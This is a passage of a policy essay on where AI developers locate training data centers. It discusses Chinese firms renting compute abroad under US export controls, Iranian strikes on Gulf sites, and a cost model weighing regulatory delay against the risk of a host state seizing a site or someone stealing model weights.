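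Some Chinese companies took on large commitments. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes internal records from Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, that show about $13.3 billion in deals, deposits, loans and linked transactions in 2024 and 2025. A Singaporean unit of Alibaba appears often in them, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity through 2028. Even if Alibaba owned none of the chips, it could lose a lot of money if a government shut Megaspeed down.

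Chinese firms have also sought computing power outside South-East Asia. In 2024 they used middlemen and cryptocurrency payments to rent more than 300 servers with H100 chips in Brisbane, Australia, according to OECD's *Chinese Firms Bypass US Sanctions to Secure Nvidia H100 AI Compute* (2024). In 2026 Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, looked for capacity in Europe, mainly to serve users, but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. At the time, American law did not restrict cloud companies from selling it computing power (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

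Moonshot may also have gone beyond lawful renting. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), which reports the accusation. In November, Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. Kratsios said only that training was "likely", so it remains uncertain whether Moonshot trained anything in Thailand, but several independent reports describe it looking for restricted chips wherever it could find them.

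### What the host governments did

None of these accounts describes a host government seizing a Chinese developer's computing equipment or copying its model. The Malaysian and Singaporean governments mostly had to decide how much to help enforce American rules.

After the Wall Street Journal's story, Malaysia said it was checking whether companies were using the country to evade American export controls (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025). Singapore had already accused three people of lying about where a shipment of Nvidia servers would end up. It said it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls but would not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to evade them.

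Malaysia became stricter in November 2026, when it advised data center operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). A Chinese developer renting through one of these companies could lose its cluster even though Malaysia had no dispute with the developer and seized no property. This is a kind of host-state risk, but the pressure came from the US government.

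Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Much of the demand for its data centers comes from Chinese customers, but they run on American chips. A host that depends on both has to give up some customers to keep its supplier, and is more likely to evict a tenant than to spy on it.

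### The remote-access rule

On 19 November 2026 a new rule removed much of the difference in how American regulations treat owning chips and renting them. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The restriction still applies after delivery, so a data center that bought the chips for other customers needs a licence before it uses them to give Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing.

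The rule sets that amount at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The first buildings at Stargate UAE should hold that much in about 0.6 megawatts. The Chinese company in Malaysia rented about 300 servers, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. If they were H100s, that one customer used more than three times the limit. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several buildings, because data centers that share work over a network count as one. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, concludes that the limit covers almost any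 AI data center.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt, provided the exporter reports the transaction. The rule formally removed the control category for model weights, which the Commerce Department had stopped enforcing in 2025.

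Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This penalty is more serious than it sounds, because a data center that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its other customers too.

Most of the rule's effects on training are still only forecast. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026 but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

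The rule accounts for only part of that delay. Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. And Moonshot's estimate assumes that it gets no licence and finds no other supply, which seems a little unlikely given its record. Still, a company that could easily replace foreign chips would not expect its release cycle to double without them.

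The rental market moved faster, and the price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 to $7.19, between the end of October and 24 November. The head of a price-tracking company said Asian data centers were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). Singapore was still studying the rule in mid-November, when Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end the region's data center boom.

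The rule does much less to stop Chinese models from running abroad once they are trained. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) counts at least 16 companies headquartered outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Anyone can download published weights and serve them, so a limit on Chinese customers mainly affects training and Chinese companies' own cloud services.

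This case is strong evidence that regulation moves training. American export controls pushed Chinese developers to countries where they had to trust foreign data center owners, use local shell companies and carry data through customs. DeepSeek, which already had chips at home, did not go. The second rule could now send the others back or slow them down. The risk from host governments apparently did not deter them, although it was small for a developer that rented its servers and published its weights.

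### Where American developers train

American developers can get American chips at home, and the frontier training runs whose locations are publicly known were in the United States. A Microsoft executive said in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 was made west of Des Moines, Iowa. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas, and xAI trained Grok 3 in Memphis, Tennessee. Developers do not name the site for every model, so a run abroad could have gone unreported.

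The largest training projects they have disclosed are also in the United States. Anthropic uses Amazon's Project Rainier in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. In November 2025 Anthropic also announced $50 billion of data centers, starting in Texas and New York. Meta is building its biggest clusters in Ohio and Louisiana, and Microsoft has linked large training sites in Wisconsin and Georgia. Google is less open about locations. It trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers, but its technical report on the models did not give their locations.

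Companies give mostly practical reasons for their choice of site. xAI chose an empty factory in Memphis and had its first cluster running in 122 days. Meta mentioned infrastructure and a reliable electricity grid when it chose Louisiana. These reasons concern cost and time to power (the time from a project's approval to running chips), and they would apply equally to a choice between two American states or between two countries.

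OpenAI and Anthropic have also given political reasons for limiting AI infrastructure abroad. OpenAI has a principle of keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America, though it allows large sites elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, writing that Anthropic opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because it was dangerous to give authoritarian governments control over part of AI's supply chain.

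That memo is the clearest sign in the public record that a host government's character affected an American developer's view of where to train. Amodei worried about more than the theft of Anthropic's weights, since a host could gain leverage from owning the site even if it never accessed a model. The memo's main purpose was to explain why Anthropic would seek Gulf investment after all. Anthropic therefore treated Gulf money and Gulf training sites differently, which is some evidence that it objected to the sites for reasons beyond a general dislike of the region's governments.

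### Foreign projects, and some that stopped

American companies put large amounts of computing abroad. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own. That month xAI and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. xAI used well under 500 megawatts to train Grok 3 at its Memphis cluster, so a lack of power would not prevent it from training a comparable model in Saudi Arabia. It is unclear from xAI's public plans whether it will.

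Some foreign projects have stopped, but host-state risk is rarely the stated reason. In April 2026, according to press reports, OpenAI put its Stargate UK project on hold, citing energy costs and regulation. This is direct evidence that regulation can deter projects, but because OpenAI gave both reasons together, it is impossible to tell how much regulation mattered on its own. The pause is also weak evidence about where OpenAI would train models, because the project was meant to run them for customers who needed them run in the UK.

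A year earlier Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft was halting talks or delaying work on data centers in Indonesia, Britain, Australia and several American states. Microsoft was also slowing down at home, so fear of foreign governments can't explain the pattern. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen linked an earlier round of cancelled leases to Microsoft's decision to support less of OpenAI's training.

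The most relevant case is the reported pause in OpenAI's plans to lease a huge data center in the UAE. It came in September 2026, after months of Iranian attacks on the country. A few days earlier, OpenAI had told Reuters that it was making "good progress on the infrastructure" there.

### The Iranian strikes

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran attacked two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Help Net Security reports that the strikes caused outages across the region. Amazon's cloud services there were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

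About a month after the strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible targets in the Gulf. Then its armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had targeted during the war. Iran did not carry out the threat against Stargate UAE.

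A third state carried out these attacks, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the UAE would seize chips or copy a model. The Emirati government wanted the data centers intact as much as their owners did. Missile strikes also differ from theft because they don't give the attacker the weights. They can destroy a cluster and interrupt a training run, but a developer with a recent checkpoint in another country can resume the run on other chips. The strikes do provide some evidence about how companies behave once a serious political risk in a host country becomes real.

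So far the main response has been to redesign sites. Reuters' sources said that, besides spreading the later phases of the 5-gigawatt campus across the country, officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Planners were adding interceptors and electronic jamming against missiles and drones, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or how much the changes would cost.

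Dispersing the campus makes it harder to destroy but less convenient for training. A large run needs very fast connections between its chips, and every extra site needs its own guards, technicians and network equipment. Frontier training could still be possible. At the density Epoch AI projects for the later Stargate UAE buildings, a single 500-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, and Google and Microsoft have shown that a developer can link several data centers for one run. Dispersed sites would be better suited to serving users than the original plan was, and would give spies more places to get in.

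OpenAI's behaviour is harder to interpret. If the Financial Times was right about the lease, the company may have stopped one expansion because of the war, the redesign, its finances or all three. But it stayed in the country, and in November it signed the new Abu Dhabi agreements that Lee reported. Regional funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion at the time. A company hoping to raise money in the Gulf has a reason to stay on good terms there even if it privately thinks the sites are too dangerous.

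Redesigning a site is also easier than abandoning it. OpenAI's partners had been building for about eight months when the war began, and Amazon's data centers were already serving customers. A developer with no projects in the Gulf could react to the same news by choosing a site in Texas instead, and nobody outside the company would know.

### Decisions that leave no trace

That last possibility makes the record hard to interpret. Companies announce the sites they build and sometimes have to explain the ones they stop, but they have no reason to announce a site that their security team rejected in the first week. If host-state risk mainly leads companies to reject sites this early, it could be keeping a great deal of training in their home countries without producing a single cancelled project.

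American developers may train at home simply because the chips are there, rather than because they fear theft or seizure abroad. Epoch AI estimated in November that Stargate UAE had no running capacity, and the big cloud companies have almost all their AI data centers in the United States. Few foreign clusters have been both large enough for a frontier training run and open to an American developer, so American developers have had few chances to turn one down.

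Their public statements don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's promise to build in America pleases Washington, and Trump's threat to tax foreign data centers gives developers more reason to make such promises. Talking about energy prices is also safer for a developer than telling a potential government investor that it doesn't trust the country's police.

The Chinese record has a larger gap, because the companies used subsidiaries and middlemen to hide who was renting. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calls the amount unknown and estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI computing by more than 60 percent. King projects that China will own less than 5 percent as much computing as the United States in 2026. If China owned 5 units for every 100 in the United States, renting another 3 would raise its total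 by 60 percent. Several leading Chinese developers reportedly moved training abroad, but the fraction of Chinese training that moved is unknown.

Better evidence may come from Malaysia in 2027. If Chinese tenants have to leave, landlords there will have idle modern chips to rent at falling prices. American developers could then rent them, since the November rule largely exempts American companies from its new licence requirement for Malaysia. If they use the chips to serve users but keep their frontier training runs in the United States, a shortage of foreign chips will no longer be much of an explanation for training at home.

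## Host-state risk and regulation compared in numbers

A developer choosing between a site at home and one abroad can compare regulation and host-state risk by the share of the site's value it expects to lose to each. The loss from regulation is easier to estimate, because regulation mostly delays a data center, and there is a detailed public estimate of what that time is worth.

### What a year's delay costs

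*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models the finances of the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The model covers twelve years of costs, taxes and revenue, and the site's estimated value afterwards. An American site has a life cycle value of roughly $10 billion. Opening it a year late reduces that value by about $550 million, or 5.5 percent.

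None of the other outside costs tested is nearly as large. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, losing the usual state tax incentives costs $338 million, and a 20 percent tariff on servers costs $172 million if buyers bear 60 percent of it. Land and labour matter even less, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

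The UAE ranks first and the United States second, largely because big projects open fastest in those two countries. Time to power is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. A site in the UAE is worth only 3.5 percent more than an American one. The United States would overtake the UAE if its projects opened nine months sooner, and would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if they opened a year later.

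That ranking leaves out the war with Iran, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues add two scenarios for the UAE:

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs other than computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

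Even the short war puts the UAE behind the United States, before anyone counts the risk of seizure or theft.

The insurance figures in both scenarios look low. Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said in April that the annual premium for $100 million of war and terrorism cover had risen from $250,000 to $5 million, or 5 percent of the sum insured. At Stargate UAE's projected cost per megawatt, a 100-megawatt site would cost about $3.8 billion. Insuring all of it at April's price would cost $190 million a year, slightly more than the $178 million cost of a three-month delay. Premiums may well fall once the fighting stops, but an owner can't count on cover being available. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) warns of insurers cancelling at short notice and excluding wider areas.

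Even before the war, a developer could buy at most $3 billion of cover for one property. That is about the average insured value of a data center project today, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge* (2026), but far less than a frontier site costs.

### What the model leaves out

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, and they have moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines for every country except the United States. They assume a site earns the same revenue anywhere. They also note that 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training.

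Two other limits matter more here. The timelines start when a project is announced or construction begins, so they exclude early planning and land permitting. Some delay also has nothing to do with regulation, since large transformers now take more than two years on average to arrive in North America. The model therefore shows the loss from a delay but not how much delay regulation causes.

The other limit is that the cost of delay is almost entirely interest. The model uses a real discount rate of about 6 percent, which makes $10 billion received a year late worth about $9.43 billion, a loss of $570 million. That is slightly more than the model's $550 million, or 5.5 percent, so discounting alone can explain the cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a late developer also falls behind in the race to build better models, but the $550 million does not seem to include this. The 5.5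 percent figure is sensible for a company renting out chips but probably too low for a frontier developer, perhaps by a lot.

### Four kinds of regulation

People who say that regulation will drive AI training abroad often don't say which regulation they mean, and the costs differ enormously.

A duty to report is the cheapest form of regulation. The European Union requires operators of all but small data centers to report their energy use, and the Biden administration required developers to report their largest training runs. If such a duty costs $2 million a year in staff and lawyers, which seems a high estimate, it costs $24 million over twelve years, or 0.24 percent of the value of a 100-megawatt site.

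*Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025) argues that American reporting rules made hosting in the Gulf more attractive. According to the article, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a proposed rule on identifying foreign cloud customers added disclosures and reviews for Gulf customers of American cloud companies. Saudi and Emirati rules already favoured keeping data in the country, and Huawei had a cloud region ready in Riyadh. Some customers therefore preferred Huawei for projects that could not wait.

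This is plausible, but it is not evidence that reporting drives frontier training abroad. The customers were already in the Gulf, and the article describes "not a documented wave of migrations" but a tilt in purchasing. It names no customer who switched. The tilt also came from delay and uncertainty rather than the burden of filing a report. A report that an official must approve before a run starts delays the run as a permit would, but sending one after the start adds almost no burden.

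Permitting delays cost 5.5 percent a year, but a developer can often avoid them without leaving the United States. OpenAI's Abilene site got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks. The Texas grid connects new projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the country. Congress may also shorten the wait. On 19 November the Senate passed a bill to speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines, and it now goes to the House (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

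A construction moratorium works like a longer delay, and its effect depends on how much territory it covers. Several American counties have moratoriums, and some states are considering them. Barnes (2026) suggests in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* that companies may look to Latin America for a more pliant environment. But a developer turned away by a county in Virginia will usually try another county or state first. Only a national moratorium would prevent that. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought unlikely to take effect. They wrote that in June, before voters angry about data centers helped Democrats win Congress, but a president who champions the industry could still veto the proposal. At a 6 percent discount rate, a three-year national moratorium would reduce a site's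 value by 16 percent.

A cap or ban on training could cost a developer everything a training site at home would have earned. If the law covered only domestic sites, the developer would have a very strong reason to train abroad. If it covered the company wherever it trained, the developer could escape it only by moving the whole company abroad, which Redwood thinks the US government could prevent.

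### The hazard that cancels the gain

To compare these costs with the risk of seizure, suppose that a site earns its value evenly over T years. In each year there is a chance h, the annual hazard, that the host state seizes the site and the developer loses everything it had still to earn. The chance that the site is still in the developer's hands after t years is e^(−ht). Averaging that over the whole period gives the share of the value the developer expects to keep, and the rest is the expected loss:

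expected share lost = 1 − (1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ (hT)

When the hazard is small, this is close to hT ÷ 2. A hazard of 0.95 percent a year gives about an 11 percent chance of seizure over twelve years. A seizure comes halfway through on average, so the developer expects to lose half of 11 percent, or 5.5 percent, which equals what it gains by starting a year sooner.

The table gives the hazard, beyond any similar risk at home, that would cancel the benefit of avoiding each kind of regulation. The twelve-year period comes from the Carnegie model, and the five-year period suits a site that earns most of its money from its first chips.

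| What the developer avoids by going abroad | Share of value | Break-even hazard, 12 years | Break-even hazard, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty at $2 million a year (assumed) | 0.24% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Three-month delay | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| One-year delay | 5.5% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Three-year national moratorium | 16% | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Moving abroad to escape the reporting duty makes sense only if the developer believes the chance of seizure there is less than 1 in 2,500 a year. Developers probably can't be that sure of any government, including their own. By contrast, a developer banned from training at home would earn nothing by staying. Even with a seizure hazard of 10 percent a year, it would expect to keep 58 percent of a foreign site's value over twelve years, or 79 percent over five. Chinese developers' use of South-East Asian data centers fits this pattern, since American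 export controls had left them without the best chips at home.

The UAE's actual lead over the United States is 3.5 percent, not 5.5, and an added hazard of 0.6 percent over twelve years would cancel it. The UAE has no lead in either war scenario. On these numbers, the Gulf looks attractive only if the war does little lasting damage or if building in the United States gets slower.

Some of the simplifications make seizure look less costly than it is. The $10 billion is what is left after the owner pays for the chips, so the seizure of a new cluster would also cost the owner the several billion dollars just spent on them. The model also counts the site's value after year twelve, which a late seizure would destroy too. On the other hand, the owner might recover something from insurers or through arbitration, and a developer that rents its chips has much less to lose. A frontier developer may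 also gain far more than 5.5 percent from starting a year early. If it gains 20 percent, it could accept a hazard of 3.9 percent over twelve years or 9.3 percent over five.

Nobody has measured the hazard of seizure for data centers. The closest market price is the premium for war insurance, which covers a different event but is set by people with money at stake. Insurers seeking a profit charge more than they expect to pay out, so the pre-war premium of 0.25 percent implies an expected annual loss below 0.25 percent, well under the break-even hazard for a one-year delay. April's premium of 5 percent is well above that break-even hazard, although premiums in a crisis also reflect a shortage of willing insurers.

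Those two prices are only months apart. A developer that signs a twelve-year lease in a calm year is exposed to the average hazard over all twelve years, and one or two very bad years may account for most of that average.

### Adding the risk of theft

Theft needs a separate term, because the developer keeps the site and loses part of the model's value:

gain from going abroad > expected loss from seizure + (added chance of theft × value lost)

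We assume that a 100-megawatt site gains $550 million by opening a year sooner abroad, and that a seizure hazard of 0.5 percent over five years costs it $124 million. That leaves $426 million to offset losses from theft. For a 1,000-megawatt site, we assume that the gain and the seizure loss are ten times as large. The last two columns show how much the chance of theft at some point in the site's life could rise before the foreign site stopped being worthwhile. The values lost are invented.

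| Value lost if someone steals the weights | 100 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 43% | Always worthwhile |
| $5 billion | 8.5% | 85% |
| $20 billion | 2.1% | 21% |
| $50 billion | 0.9% | 8.5% |

A small site abroad is a poor place for a valuable model, because the gain from opening early grows with the size of the site, while the loss from a stolen model is the same wherever it was trained. It makes little sense to put weights worth $20 billion in a building that earns an extra $550 million by opening early. This is also a reason not to serve a company's best model from many small foreign sites, since each needs a copy of the weights.

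The 1,000-megawatt column is closer to a frontier training site. At that size, a developer could accept a 21 percent added chance of losing $20 billion and still gain overall. But larger clusters generally train more valuable models, so a developer who reads further right in the table should probably read further down as well. The column also assumes a full year's head start. With only the UAE's pre-war lead of 3.5 percent, the tolerable chance falls from 21 percent to 11 percent.

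### Who pays for a stolen model

These sums include only the developer's losses, but a stolen model could also harm others by helping a rival army or a criminal hacker. Suppose a theft costs $50 billion in all, of which the developer bears $20 billion. At a 1,000-megawatt site, the developer would accept an added theft risk of up to 21 percent, but only 8.5 percent if it bore the full cost. At any risk between those two figures, the site would benefit the company but leave its home country worse off.

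Brookings says that ordinary commercial siting decisions do not capture the national-security risks of foreign sites, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that "the market may not price in" the geopolitical risks of building heavily in the Gulf. Neither measures this, but there are some signs that they are right. The Carnegie model, which draws on equity research and industry interviews to explain what drives companies' decisions, has inputs for tariffs, taxes, cooling and war insurance, but none for stolen weights. Companies pay premiums to insure against war damage, but no insurer charges them for the risk that weights will be secretly copied.

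Developers' security at home is a better test, because they control it. Frontier companies protect their weights mainly against criminals and ordinary insiders, not the most capable states. A developer that expected to bear all the harm from theft by a foreign government would presumably spend more and accept slower research to prevent it. This evidence is not conclusive either, since protection against the best state hackers may not yet be possible at any price.

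Developers bear much of the harm from a leak themselves. They lose their lead over competitors, and a government that blamed them could cancel contracts or refuse export licences. But competition makes it harder for any one developer to act on this risk. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, warn of a "race to the bottom" in which every developer feels pressure to use cheap Gulf energy and capital because its rivals do. A company that stays home for its country's sake may lose customers to one that does not. Developers therefore probably leave part of the harm to their home state, though nobody knows how much.

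### Where different authors would build

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a long essay by a former OpenAI employee, argued against building large clusters in the Gulf because America must control the core infrastructure for the most powerful AI. Aschenbrenner feared that a Middle Eastern ruler could steal the weights or seize the machines, and he thought that American natural gas could power clusters in the United States instead. Less than a year later, the White House was celebrating the Abu Dhabi campus. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls ran against the security response that Aschenbrenner expected.

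Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, took a milder position in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He writes that less democratic governments with large data centers "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI running in them for their own ends. He ranks this well below the danger from China, because such countries can run frontier models but not build better ones. He accepts that data centers controlled by companies from democratic countries could help democracies compete with China, and that they pose little risk unless they are very large. On balance, he advises caution about very large sites where the rule of law is weaker.

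Other authors would send the overflow to allies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway. They would let American companies run some data centers in the Gulf, but not their largest operations, and would allow Emirati companies only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) proposes keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, with Australia and the United Kingdom as trusted partners, and offering less advanced computing to other countries. *The Answer to America’s Data Center Problem* (Nie Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) also favours global partnerships, and calls on companies and politicians to rebuild Americans’ trust in AI.

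The War on the Rocks article is more favorable to using Gulf sites, under certain conditions. Frontier weights would stay inside protected hardware with logs that American auditors could read. Contracts would automatically cut a partner's computing if a restricted company or person gained access, and workloads could move to an allied country in an emergency. These conditions would help against a careless partner or a Chinese supplier, but less against a host government willing to attack the hardware, since current chips do not reliably resist physical attack.

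The Carnegie numbers support the case for building in some allied countries. A one-year American delay would make Finland and Canada better sites than the United States, without the Gulf's political risks. A developer leaving to avoid American regulation would therefore have alternatives to the UAE. The case for Britain is weaker because its time to power is 34 months, a year longer than the UAE's, and someone would have to pay for the extra year.

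### Sorting workloads by country

Most of these papers would allow some AI work abroad and keep the rest at home. Brookings asks which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. One answer is to keep frontier training and research at home or with close allies, serve the newest models only from sites that meet strict security rules, and let older or openly published models run almost anywhere.

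A developer gives up little by keeping training at home, because training can happen far from customers. Serving users is the work that other countries most often want done locally, because of privacy and data laws. Moving that work abroad can also relieve a power shortage at home, since every megawatt of serving that OpenAI moves from Texas to Abu Dhabi frees a megawatt in Texas for training.

Allowing a foreign site to serve models but not train them could still cost its owner a good deal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that new chips are used first for training, which keeps them almost fully busy, and later for serving users, when they are idle more often. A site barred from training could lose that busy first phase. In their model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent. If the effect is the same in reverse, losing just over 3 percent of revenue would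 cost as much as opening a year late. However, demand for AI services is currently strong, so the chips may stay busy anyway.

Enforcement is a bigger problem, because the same chips can train or serve a model, and counting racks would not show which they were doing. A limit on the size of each foreign site would be easier to check. It would also address Amodei's worry. Sorting sites by workload does not, because a government that seized a huge serving site could run millions of copies of a finished model without training anything.

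Unless Congress wrote in exceptions, President Trump's proposed tax on foreign data centers would charge a site in Finland serving last year's model the same rate as one in Abu Dhabi training next year's. On a 100-megawatt site costing $3.8 billion, a tax of about 9 percent would eliminate the UAE's pre-war lead, and one of about 14 percent would cancel the gain from opening a year sooner.
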